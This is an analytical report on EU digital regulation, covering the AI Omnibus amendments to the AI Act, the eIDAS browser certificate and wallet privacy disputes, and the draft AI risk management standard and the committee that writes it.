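- **Option B:** the package, with a deadline of 2 August 2027 for the Commission to act on equivalent requirements. The Commission could also limit Article 17, on quality management.
- **Option C:** the same package and deadline, but the Commission could limit all of Articles 17 to 25, which contain further duties for providers and other companies in the supply chain.
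- **Option D:** moving the Machinery Regulation to Section B.

Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May, and ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May. The final law combines the wider scope and deadline of option C with the transfer in option D. Governments accepted the transfer of machinery three weeks after almost all of them had opposed moving any law. In return, they kept the other eleven laws in Section A. The stated reason, in recital 42, is that the AI Act and machinery law might overlap and that the machinery sector has a "specific nature". This does not explain why machinery should be moved but not lifts. The Council's notes do not record which governments changed their minds or why.

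Staff probably drafted these options, and they may have influenced the final compromise by including machinery as an example on 17 April. But the transfer was a political decision. Ambassadors knew what they were giving up, and the presidency had put the transfer to them twice, in plain words and as a separate option.

Two smaller changes to the package are harder to trace. One is that the final law omits the clause on risks that a system manifestly does not pose. The presidency had justified that clause mainly with the example of machinery, so the transfer may have made it seem unnecessary.

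The other change, made after 30 April, removed a reference to cybersecurity. AI in a product can be high-risk only if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The April draft disregarded assessments needed solely because of risks, such as radio interference, that did not concern "health and safety of persons or cybersecurity". The final law does not mention cybersecurity there. AI in a product that needs an outside assessment only for cybersecurity reasons would have stayed in the high-risk class under the April wording, but it now appears to fall outside that class, so its developers would not have to meet the high-risk requirements.

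### From implementing acts to delegated acts

Article 2(13) gives the Commission a new power to limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act for high-risk AI in products that remain in Section A. The Commission may use this power only where a product law provides an equivalent or higher level of protection, and only if the overall level of protection does not fall. By 2 August 2027 it must specify which systems qualify, which requirements it is limiting, and how far.

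These are substantive choices. If Commission officials decide that the toy safety rules already protect children as well as Article 15 does, a toy maker may no longer have to meet Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness. Otherwise, it must meet both sets of rules.

Every version of Article 2(13) in the note of 30 April provided for implementing acts. The text that ambassadors in the Council of the EU confirmed on 13 May provided for delegated acts instead. The covering note gives no reason for the change. The lawyers may have insisted on it, because limiting a law's requirements comes close to amending the law, which calls for a delegated act. Parliament also had an obvious interest in the change.

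Under the April drafts, a committee of national officials would have voted on each act, and Parliament could not have blocked any of them. Under the final law, national experts advise but do not vote, and Parliament and the Council can each veto an act. Parliament's experts can also attend the meetings at which the Commission prepares the acts, and Parliament receives the documents when the national experts do.

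The switch therefore moves some control from civil servants to elected politicians, but national officials lose the leverage over details that their vote gave them. A member of Parliament who dislikes one exemption for toys can only try to win a majority against the whole act, even if it also covers lifts.

If Parliament vetoes an act under Article 2(13), the AI Act's requirements continue to apply in full. Members who want strict rules can therefore threaten a veto without risking a gap in protection.

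For machinery, the same threat could backfire. The Machinery Regulation is now in Section B, so the Commission has to add requirements for high-risk AI to it by delegated act. These requirements must reflect those in the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. If Parliament or the Council blocks the act, or the Commission is late, the AI system in the industrial saw will have to meet only the existing machinery rules. Parliament and the Council also have only two months to object to such an act, extendable by two, compared with three months, extendable by three, under the AI Act.

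Until machinery has its own standards or common specifications for high-risk AI, manufacturers can follow those written for the AI Act and benefit from the presumption of conformity. But a standard only helps a company meet a legal requirement, and the Commission still has to write that requirement for machinery.

### The Commission powers that recital 41 removes

Article 2(13) gave the Commission a new power, but other amendments removed three of its powers to adopt implementing acts. Recital 41 lists these three powers and explains that the EU should set uniform conditions for applying the Act only where "strictly necessary".

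Codes of practice are voluntary documents that companies can use to show compliance. Under the 2024 Act, the Commission could formally approve a code for general-purpose models, giving it general validity throughout the EU. It had a similar power over codes on marking and labelling AI-generated content. In both cases, a committee of national officials would have voted on the approval.

The Commission now assesses alone whether a code is adequate. It must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, in which the member states are represented, but the Board cannot block the assessment. Parliament had wanted the Commission to also take account of other relevant authorities when assessing codes for general-purpose models. By 17 April, staff had left those authorities out of the text in a green row.

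According to the recital, codes do not need formal approval because they have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity. That is true in law, but it understates how much the assessment matters in practice, since the same recital confirms that providers can rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. If officials accept a code with weak safety commitments, national governments can criticise the decision but can no longer vote on it. Parliament loses little, because it never had a veto over these approvals.

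The removal is also less complete than the recital suggests. If the Commission finds a code on AI-generated content inadequate, Article 50(7) still allows it to adopt binding common rules by implementing act. National officials would vote on those rules, but they have no say if the Commission accepts the code.

The third power concerned monitoring after a product is on the market. Providers of high-risk systems must have a plan for collecting and analysing information about how their systems perform in use. The 2024 Act required the Commission to set a template for this plan in an implementing act. Under the amended Article 72(3), the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

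Providers must still monitor their systems, and the monitoring plan remains part of the technical documentation that authorities can inspect, but there is no longer a common minimum for what the plan must contain. The recital presents this as flexibility, since a company can adapt the plan to its organisation. The change may make plans harder for inspectors to compare, and a company that wants to record little about failures will have more freedom to do so. Commission officials will still write the template, and many companies will probably use it, but the member states will not vote on it and an inspector cannot penalise a company merely for departing from it.

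### The delay of the high-risk rules

The best-known part of the Omnibus delays the high-risk requirements. They will apply to systems with a listed sensitive use, such as software that ranks job applicants, from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. They will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU gave two main reasons for the delay. Standards, common specifications and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that had to supervise the rules. In their view, applying the requirements on the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than was justified. They did not argue that the requirements themselves were wrong.

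The people who write the standards missed their deadlines, for reasons explained in the later section on their committee. They had no power to postpone the law themselves, but the lack of standards became an argument for changing dates that politicians had fixed in 2024. This differs from the influence of choosing a word or a threshold, and it can occur without anybody wanting the result. The Commission openly gave the reason for the delay in its proposal, and Parliament and the Council could have refused it.

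The law does not guarantee that the support will be ready next time. Recital 40 states that the Commission "should ensure" that the necessary measures are in place in due time, but the new dates apply whether or not the standards are finished. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them unless politicians pass another amendment.

The delay will also have effects after 2027, because high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply do not have to meet them unless their design changes significantly. Recital 39 extends this exemption to every unit of the same type and model if the company lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before that date. Staff had marked that passage green by 17 April, with the Commission's wording unchanged.

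Postponing the start by 16 months therefore gives companies that much longer to launch systems under the exemption. A company that starts selling applicant-ranking software in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting Article 15. If the software is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030.

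## The digital identity law: browser certificates and wallet privacy

The EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation governs electronic identification and services such as electronic signatures. Parliament and the Council revised it in April 2024 through Regulation (EU) 2024/1183. The revision requires web browsers to recognise certain website certificates. It also requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a smartphone app that stores official credentials, such as an identity card or a diploma. Outside security experts objected to both parts, and they objected to the certificate rules before the EU had published them.

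### How a browser decides to trust a website

When somebody opens their bank's website, the browser has to make sure that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. It does this in four steps:

1. The website sends a certificate containing its domain name and a public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for websites, has signed it.
2. The browser checks the signature against its own list of trusted authorities, called a root store.
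3. The browser checks that the name matches the address and that the certificate is still valid.
4. The website proves that it holds the private key belonging to the public key, and the two sides agree on a key to encrypt the session.

The weak point is the root store. *How does Article 45 enable the interception of web traffic?*, a campaign page from Last Chance for eIDAS, explains that any authority in the store can issue a certificate for any website, even one that uses a different authority. A dishonest authority could issue a certificate in the bank's name for a key that an eavesdropper holds. If the eavesdropper also controlled part of the network, the browser would connect to the eavesdropper without warning the user.

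Browser makers therefore vet authorities and remove those that misbehave. Some also require authorities to record their certificates in public logs, a practice called certificate transparency, so that a bank can spot a certificate it never ordered. In a *response to eIDAS briefing note* (2023), scientists who opposed the new rules wrote that several governments, including at least one in the EU, had issued fraudulent certificates to intercept traffic. Browsers then stopped trusting the authorities' keys.

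Article 45 concerns qualified certificates, which also identify the person or company behind a website. National authorities supervise the issuers, and auditors check them. The 2014 law created these certificates but did not require browsers to accept them.

### What staff added to Article 45

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have obliged browsers to recognise qualified certificates and display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way. The Council kept that wording in its mandate. Parliament accepted the duty but would have let browsers take necessary and proportionate measures against substantiated security risks, as long as they gave reasons and notified the Commission, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the issuer.

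The Council of the EU's *eID* (2023), a four-column document for internal use, records the provisional outcome of a technical meeting on 14 July 2023. Staff had marked these rules green, and their wording appears only in the fourth column:

- Qualified certificates may not be subject to any mandatory requirements beyond those in the law.
- Browsers may not take measures that conflict with their duty to recognise the certificates.
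- As an exception, a browser with substantiated security concerns may take precautionary measures against particular certificates, but it must report them.
- If the national supervisory authority investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the browser to end the measures.

Parliament's safeguard had left the decision to the browser, but the staff's version gave the final decision to a national authority. None of the three institutions' positions had included its ban on extra requirements. Politicians may have asked for some of these changes when they met on 28 June and resolved several disputes, but the table does not show that they did.

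The Spanish presidency held 19 technical meetings on the law. According to La Moncloa's *European Digital Identity Regulation (eIDAS2)* (2023), a Spanish government statement, staff finalised all the outstanding articles at the last meeting, on 11 October. The politicians held their final trilogue four weeks later, on 8 November.

### The scientists' letter

The open letter appeared on 2 November, as Internet Society's *Joint statement of scientists and NGOs on the EU's proposed eIDAS reform* (2023) confirms. It gained signatures over the following days. Biometric Update's *Hold up* counted 335 individuals and organisations early on, and Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Rules for Digital Identities and Trust Services Face Backlash* (2023) reported 504 scientists and researchers from 39 countries by 8 November.

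The signatories had read the "near-final text", according to the copy of the *Open Letter regarding the eIDAS Regulation* (2023) published by FIfF, a German association of computer scientists. They did not explain how they had obtained it. In a letter of 4 September, the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works (2023) cited row numbers from the table used in the negotiations, so drafts had been circulating outside the institutions for some time. Many of the scientists had also warned the institutions in 2022 about the Commission's original proposal.

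They objected mainly that each member state could choose keys that every browser in the EU would have to trust, and that browser makers could not withdraw this trust without a government's permission. One government could then intercept the traffic of people in every other member state. They also objected that the ban on extra requirements prevented browser makers from going beyond the law's security rules. To add a new check, such as certificate transparency, a browser maker would first have to persuade ETSI, a European standards body. Browser makers made similar arguments in Mozilla's *Industry Joint Statement on Article 45 in the EU's eIDAS Regulation* (2023) and in Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023).

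Browser makers had an interest in keeping control of their root stores, and their opponents emphasized this. The briefing note for members of Parliament, which the scientists reproduced in their reply, complained that browser companies both issued certificates and set the rules for competing issuers, with no outside oversight. It called the danger of surveillance "purely hypothetical", because a government would have to corrupt an issuer and get past its auditor and supervisor. The scientists answered that audits had failed before. DigiNotar, which issued qualified certificates, had gone bankrupt after hackers broke into it.

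Much of the dispute was about the meaning of "recognise". Defenders of Article 45 took it to mean that a browser must display the owner's identity. The scientists replied that the same certificate normally also supplies the key that secures the connection, so a browser that accepts it as proof of identity also relies on it for security. No standard yet existed for separating the two functions. A statement by the issuers' trade group, European Signature Dialog, made the scientists' fear look reasonable. Last Chance for eIDAS (2023) quoted the group as saying that browsers should trust these certificates because they were on the EU's list, and could take proposals for further checks to ETSI.

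### A change to the recital

The negotiators changed recital 32 but not the articles. In the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2023), the presidency told ambassadors that browser providers remained free to protect web security and encryption in the way they considered most appropriate. Its summary did not mention the ban on extra requirements. On 9 November the Commission called the concerns in the letter a "misunderstanding", according to Last Chance for eIDAS.

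The scientists welcomed the recital but argued in their *response to eIDAS briefing note* that it contradicted the articles. They pointed out that the Court of Justice does not allow a recital to restrict rights granted in an article. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB, 2023), which helps oversee internet standards, had also co-signed the letter. It wrote that the talks had ended without appropriately addressing the experts' concerns.

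The recital probably matters more than the critics allowed, because the articles do not define "recognise" and a court can use a recital to interpret an unclear word. A browser maker could argue that it may display the identity from a qualified certificate and rely on a different certificate for encryption. But the recital cannot remove the ban on extra requirements or the supervisor's power to end precautionary measures. Better Regulation's *Article 45a Cybersecurity precautionary measures* (2024), a copy of the article in force, opens with almost the same wording that staff marked green in July 2023.

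Outsiders had little time to contest the result. Commission officials told national experts that Parliament had published the provisional text on 8 November, but campaigners were still asking for it a week later, and the blog post *Final text of article 45 in #EIDAS2 Regulation* (2023) dates its publication to 16 November. Ambassadors endorsed the agreement the next day. The Council of the EU later acknowledged in a correction that a software fault had left parts of their text missing, misplaced or duplicated. Parliament's industry committee approved the deal on 28 November. By then, rejecting Article 45 would have meant reopening the agreement on the whole law, including the wallet.

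The Commission has since adopted standards for the certificates. A recital in EU Implementing Regulation 2025/2527 repeats that browsers are free to secure web traffic as they see fit, which suggests the Commission still stands by the 2023 compromise. According to *eIDAS*, a page by the wallet company iGrant, these rules apply only from 6 January 2027, so the compromise has not yet been tested in practice.

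### What unlinkability means

Somebody might use the wallet to prove to a wine shop, and later to a dating site, that they are over 18. Neither service needs to know their name. The wallet is unlinkable if the two services cannot tell that the same person visited both.

Services can match their records on a user even if the wallet hides the user's name. The issuer of a credential, such as a government office, signs it, and the signature is a long number unique to that credential. If the wallet shows two services the same signature, they can use it to match their records. They can also do this with the public key that ties the credential to the phone.

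One remedy is batch issuance, in which the issuer supplies many credentials with different signatures and keys, and the wallet uses each one once. The wine shop and the dating site then see unrelated numbers. But the issuer can recognise the signatures it created, so it can still identify the customer if a service shares its records.

Anonymous credentials close this gap with a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The wallet proves that it holds a validly signed credential showing an age over 18, but never shows the signature. Each proof looks different, even to the issuer. Lehmann, a cryptographer, compares the methods in a set of slides on the wallet:

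| Method | Can two services link a user? | Can a service and the issuer link a user? |
|---|---|---|
| One reusable signature | Yes | Yes |
| Batch issuance | No, with trade-offs | Yes |
| Anonymous credentials | No | No |

None of these methods helps when the service legitimately needs the user's name, as a bank does when it opens an account.

### What the law requires of the wallet

Parliament's mandate required the wallet to use a zero-knowledge proof where a service did not need to identify the user. In September 2023 epicenter.works reported that the Commission wanted to delete this requirement, arguing that it favoured one technology and would not withstand attacks by quantum computers. The group rejected both arguments and also criticised the Commission for trying to remove a safeguard that stopped governments from observing how people used their wallets.

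Zero-knowledge proofs ended up in a recital, as an example of what member states "should" integrate, and this time the presidency told ambassadors so in its covering note. Article 5a(16) sets the goal without naming a method. The wallet's technical framework must not let issuers obtain data that would let them track or link transactions, and it must "enable" techniques that ensure unlinkability where a service does not need to identify the user. The open letter had called for "mandate" instead of "enable", out of concern that member states could choose not to offer unlinkability at all.

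*Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) points out that the published law called for techniques that ensure "unlikeability" instead of "unlinkability", an error the EU corrected only in April 2025.

Digital rights groups did win some of their demands. The Commission had wanted to mention open-source software only in a recital, but the negotiators wrote into an article that the wallet's source code must be openly licensed, with exceptions for some components. They also dropped the Commission's proposal to give each user a unique and persistent identifier, which would have made it easy to link a user's activities.

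### From the law to the wallet's design

Parliament wanted the Commission to set the wallet's technical specifications by delegated act. In the July 2023 table, staff replaced that paragraph with a Council text that covered a narrower subject and provided for an implementing act, and they marked the row green. The Commission now sets the specifications through implementing acts, which Parliament cannot veto.

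Much of the preparation takes place in the Architecture and Reference Framework, a technical document that the Commission writes with experts from the member states. It is not law, but the implementing acts can make its specifications binding. The experts' meeting on 23 November 2023 was closed to the public. According to its minutes, the European Commission's *53rd Meeting of the eIDAS Expert Group* (2024), officials had prepared the framework for publication but paused its release to prevent "potential abuse or manipulation". They also promised to involve the public more, and later versions appeared on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss their work.

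Cryptographers used that opening in 2024 to tell the Commission that the design fell short of the law's privacy requirements because it relied on methods "never designed for such requirements". They saw no way to repair it and called for a larger redesign, preferably using anonymous credentials, according to prplcdclnw's repost of *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital Identity's ARF*.

Phone hardware was the practical obstacle to anonymous credentials. A wallet has to keep its keys in certified, tamper-resistant hardware, and ordinary phones support only standard types of signature. *Follow-up to Cryptographers' Feedback on the EUDI ARF* (July 2024) proposed a way to combine anonymous credentials with such hardware.

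The draft implementing acts raised the same problem. Partisia's *A cryptographer's feedback on the European Digital Identity Framework*, a blog post by a cryptography company, objected that the drafts made ISO 18013-5, a standard for mobile driving licences, the only standard for the wallet's credentials, and argued that this gave up unlinkability. The technical choice of a standard can decide whether a wallet can deliver what Article 5a provides for.

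The Commission responded with batch issuance rather than the redesign, so a service and the issuer can still link a user. Lehmann concludes that the design does not satisfy the law. The Commission could reply that "enable" allows for better techniques later, and that data protection law already forbids much of this sharing. That reply is weaker against the ban on issuers obtaining data that lets them link transactions, because batch issuance does not technically prevent them from obtaining it.

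By 2026 the Commission had released version 3.0.0 of the framework, but a certification scheme was still in draft (Sokolov, 2026, *Who Assures the Verifier?*). Moro (2026) found that the framework still defaulted to formats that do not provide true cryptographic unlinkability. The European Data Protection Supervisor had recommended anonymous credentials to protect against linking in *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025), but acknowledged that few organisations had adopted them.

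Unlinkability also creates a security problem. Several people could pool their credentials, such as one person's age and another's diploma, and present them as one user's. A service that cannot link credentials may not detect this. *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (2026), published two months before the wallets were due, found that the framework specified no explicit mechanism for tying such credentials to one person, and left open how to do so without giving up unlinkability.

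## The risk management standard and the meaning of acceptable risk

The wallet law named the privacy property that the wallet's designers had to achieve. Article 9 of the AI Act gives less guidance. It requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes this judgement or by what measure. The draft risk management standard from JTC 21, the committee that writes the Act's standards, lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable.

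### The steps in Article 9

Providers must manage risks throughout a system's life, repeating four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that appear in data collected after the system is on the market.
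4. Adopt measures that target the risks.

These measures include removing or reducing risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and controlling the risks that design cannot remove. The provider must also give the companies that use the system the information they need and, where appropriate, training. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical documentation. The residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these measures, must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

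Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance, but the law itself sets no numbers. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) points out that neither the AI Act nor the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, defines "acceptable". *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act's criteria are often abstract, which leaves part of the concrete assessment to the companies that provide or use a system.

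The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this unworkable, especially on a narrow reading. A company can nearly always lower an error rate a little further if it spends enough. They preferred Parliament's amendments because these introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis, and were more open about the value judgements involved. The published Article 9 limits design measures to what is technically feasible but does not apply a reasonableness test to the residual risk. Staff probably settled this wording, since the article was among those they prepared for confirmation in 2023.

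### What the Commission asked the standard to supply

The European Commission's standardisation request covers risk management in two short paragraphs. The Commission asked for specifications that cover every element of Article 9, treat risk management as a continuous process and use the Act's definition of risk. It did not explain what makes a residual risk acceptable.

The general part of the request requires standards to include, where applicable, "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods for assessing compliance. Standards must also help ensure that high-risk systems do not pose "unacceptable risks" to important public interests, although the request does not define this term either. CEN and CENELEC must also gather expertise on fundamental rights. If a standard defines a term differently from the Act, the Act's definition prevails.

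The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, gave more detailed expectations in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief published shortly after the Act. According to the JRC, the risk standard should define the processes and outcomes that providers must achieve, and the criteria and priorities they must observe, but it does not have to prescribe particular safeguards for every system. Providers should test their safeguards with suitable metrics and thresholds to show that they work. The JRC also warned against requirements that are too abstract or open, because a standard has to be precise enough for somebody to check compliance.

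### Two definitions of risk

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management for organisations, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are normally the organisation's own, such as profit, reputation or compliance with the law.

The two definitions can lead to similar results if one of a company's objectives is to treat other people fairly. They diverge when harm to other people costs the company little. If hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, for example, the applicant will usually never learn of the mistake. The provider may therefore lose nothing and can record a small risk under ISO 31000, even though the applicant has lost the chance of a job. The provider can also deal with the risk by buying insurance or by making its customers liable in the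 contract, which protects the provider but does not help the applicant.

The Commission did not simply adopt existing ISO standards, mainly because of a difference in whose interests they protect. The JRC found that international work on AI tended to protect the objectives of organisations, whereas the AI Act protects individuals. The Commission later assessed ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, against the Act's requirements on quality management. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective, and ruled the standard unsuitable. ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to assess how their systems affect individuals and society, but an organisation can do this and still weigh the result against its own goals.

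ISO and its sister body IEC also write product safety standards, which define risk in almost the same words as the AI Act. JTC 21 took its definition from their guide for writing such standards. The Commission therefore rejected a corporate approach to risk, not ISO's work as a whole.

Companies preparing for the Act may still be using the corporate approach. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches Article 9 to ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894, as a stopgap until the European standards are ready. A provider that builds its procedures on these ISO standards will have to check whether it has been measuring risks to itself or to the people its system affects.

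### What the draft standard contains

The scope of CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but states that the document does not specify acceptable levels of risk. The draft therefore sets out a procedure but leaves providers to set their own criteria.

JTC 21's approach has a precedent in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which contains a sentence nearly identical to the one in the scope of JTC 21's standard. For most devices above the lowest risk class, however, an outside body reviews the manufacturer's work before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, a provider of hiring software assesses its own system. It would choose the criteria, apply them and check the result, and an authority might look at its reasoning only after something had gone wrong.

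The table of contents in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) outlines the procedure. Management adopts a policy for setting the criteria. The provider then uses separate processes to set criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. After that, it analyses the risks, evaluates them, tests the system, applies controls and evaluates the remaining risk. It keeps its records in a risk management file.

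One annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, and another covers the "objective evidence" behind the criteria, so providers will probably have to justify the criteria they choose. But both annexes are "informative", meaning they contain guidance, not requirements. The binding rules on criteria are in clause 4.4. Free previews of the draft show only that clause's headings, and DIN charges at least €173.40 for the full document.

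The definitions are easier to find, because iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a page in an online standards shop, includes most of them in a free sample. Several of them limit what a provider can argue:

- **Harm** includes interference with fundamental rights as well as damage to health.
- **Interference** does not require any material loss, and the person affected need not know about it.
- **Vulnerable groups** can include people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood.
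- **Acceptable risk** is the level that people accept in a given context, based on "the current values of society".

A provider of hiring software therefore cannot dismiss a discriminatory rejection on the grounds that the applicant soon found another job. The definition of acceptable risk also refers to society's values rather than the provider's. But the provider still has to work out what those values are, and people disagree about how much unfairness in hiring is tolerable.

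The committee changed the scope before it opened the draft to comments. The Slovenian summary on the shop's page appears to preserve an earlier version, which also covered effects on organisations and the market and described methods for determining whether a set of measures would lead to an acceptable level of risk. The May 2026 text contains neither passage and states that the document is not for managing risk "faced by organizations". According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the drafters finished their text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, and the scope was under revision in February. The changes, which the Commission may have prompted, brought the draft closer to the Act's definition of risk but also made it clearer that the standard would not settle what level of risk is acceptable.

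The public enquiry began in May 2026, and DIN accepted comments on the German and English version until 11 November. iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. In late 2026 the document was still a draft, and following it did not create a presumption of conformity.

### A hiring tool with unequal error rates

Suppose a hiring tool screens 10,000 suitable applicants a year, half from group A and half from group B. It wrongly rejects 100 people from group A (2%) and 200 from group B (4%).

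A provider that considers only its own objectives might estimate that one wrongful rejection in 1,000 leads to a claim costing €50,000. Its expected loss is:

300 × 0.001 × €50,000 = €15,000 a year

Halving the error rate for group B would prevent 100 wrongful rejections and save the provider €5,000 a year. If the improvement cost €100,000, the provider could reasonably decide to keep the tool as it is.

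Under the AI Act's definition, the harm is the loss of a fair chance at a job, and its probability is 2% for one group and 4% for the other. The provider's savings are not part of the risk. If a better design could feasibly reduce the errors, Article 9 requires the provider to pursue it. But once the provider has done what is feasible, the definition does not determine whether 4% is acceptable, or whether the gap between the groups matters more than the total number of errors. A redesign that produced an error rate of 3% in both groups would remove the gap, but the tool would still wrongly reject 300 people.

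A standard could answer these questions with a threshold, and the result would depend heavily on which one the committee chose:

| Possible criterion | Result for this tool |
|---|---|
| No group's error rate may exceed 5% | Pass (4%) |
| Error rates may differ by at most one percentage point | Fail (two points) |
| No group's error rate may be more than 1.25 times another's | Fail (2 times) |
| Each group's success rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's | Pass (96% ÷ 98% = 98%) |

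The last criterion adapts the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from US employment law. It compares the people whom the tool correctly accepts, which makes the groups look almost equal, but members of group B are twice as likely to be wrongly rejected. All four criteria are objective in the sense that two inspectors applying the same one to the same data would get the same answer.

Under the draft standard, the provider would choose the criterion. One provider might adopt the 5% limit and another the limit on the ratio, and they could reach opposite conclusions about identical tools. How strictly clause 4.4 limits the choice determines how far the standard would allow this. The provider would at least have to record its criterion, so if it had ignored the gap, an inspector could ask why. A provider that used ISO 31000 might never have measured the gap.

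A provider could choose a strict criterion and still miss a real problem if its test is too small. If it tested only 200 suitable applicants from each group, it would expect four wrongful rejections in group A and eight in group B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 applicants in each group, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the same difference in rates.

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, may eventually give more help with measuring bias. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reported in April that the risk standard incorporated prEN 18283. But the May version of the risk standard lists only one other standard that providers need to apply it, and that standard covers logging, transparency and human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* confirms that the committee was still developing the bias standard during the enquiry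 on the risk standard.

### Whether these choices are political

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that standardisation was arguably where the real rule-making under the proposed AI Act would take place. The hiring example supports their argument, because choosing between the 5% limit and the limit on the ratio means deciding how to weigh the total number of errors against equality between groups. Statisticians can work out what each limit would do, but their expertise cannot settle which one is fair.

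Acceptable risk is harder to define for fundamental rights than for physical injuries, which engineers can often compare by likelihood and severity. Courts usually decide whether an interference with a right is lawful by examining its purpose and whether it was necessary in the circumstances. The draft distinguishes "qualified" rights, which the law allows to be limited under certain conditions, from "absolute" rights, which nobody may limit. It is unclear what probability of violating an absolute right would be acceptable. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, see an important role for standards in encouraging best practice, but that is a more modest task than deciding which interferences are acceptable.

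The European Commission defends the system by arguing that the law sets the aims while standards provide the technical detail. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said that EU product laws have worked this way since 1985. The Commission also checks each standard against the law before citing it, and providers do not have to follow the standard. A standard under the AI Act does not replace other laws. If an employer uses the tool from the example, a rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination, whatever the provider wrote in its risk management file.

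The Commission has the better argument on the definition of risk, because the technical committee applied a political decision rather than replacing it. Parliament and the Council put a definition in the Act, the Commission repeated it in its request, and the committee followed it even though a well-known ISO standard used a different one.

The defence is weaker on acceptable risk, because the law does not contain an aim precise enough to check the standard against, and the draft does not supply one. The committee's decision to set no thresholds is itself a political choice, because it leaves the decision to providers, who have an interest in a lenient answer. The committee could have set minimum limits for particular uses, or required providers to obtain the agreement of people whom their systems affect. In its definitions, the draft calls consultation "useful" for considering different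 views when a provider sets its criteria, though clause 4.4 may go further.

The Commission plans to review the final text using a checklist that pulls in two directions. It says a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", which counts against letting each provider choose its own criteria. But it also says a standard should avoid interpreting the law, and a fixed limit on error rates would interpret "acceptable". The checklist also calls for requirements on the product, not the company, although Article 9 mostly regulates what the company does. Officials will therefore have to use their own judgement.

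They could refuse to cite the standard, or use guidelines to explain what makes a criterion acceptable. The enquiry let outsiders ask for stricter rules, but their comments may come too late for the first edition. If the national bodies approve the draft and CEN and CENELEC then skip the formal vote, the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. Until then, if the Commission cites the first edition, providers could rely on it while using criteria they set themselves.

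## Who writes the AI standards and who checks them

The public cannot look up the members of JTC 21, the committee that writes the risk management standard. CEN and CENELEC set it up in June 2021. By January 2025 it had more than 200 registered experts, according to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), a set of written answers to a campaign group. The list of members is on an internal platform, and the Commission said data protection and copyright prevented wider sharing.

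### From the working group to the Official Journal

Experts usually pay a membership fee to the national standards body through which they join, such as AFNOR in France. They draft the standards in five working groups, where they speak for themselves or their employers and try to reach consensus. Each national body also runs a "mirror committee", which agrees the country's position on a draft. National delegations present these positions at JTC 21's plenary meetings, and only the delegations can vote.

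Four organisations with EU funding take part without a vote: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for environmental groups and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms. They can still have influence. For example, SBS chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, as the European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026.

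Outsiders can see some stages much better than others:

| Stage | Who decides | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Experts in working groups | Project titles and general progress |
| National positions | Mirror committees | Membership, in a few countries |
| Public enquiry and formal vote | National bodies | The draft, usually for a fee, with a chance to comment during the enquiry |
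| Assessment | Commission officials | The checklist they use |
| Citation in the Official Journal | Commission | The decision, and the standard itself on request |

Drafting is the most closed stage. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents inside the committee and tell experts in a code of conduct not to reveal who else took part. JTC 21's inclusiveness newsletter, which ETUC publishes, refers readers who want details of a project to their national standards body. The Commission similarly says that anyone interested can register and ask to participate. That can be slow. *Bias baked in*, the January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory investigation that prompted the Commission's written answers, cites an expert from a non-profit organisation who said it had taken nine months to get access to documents.

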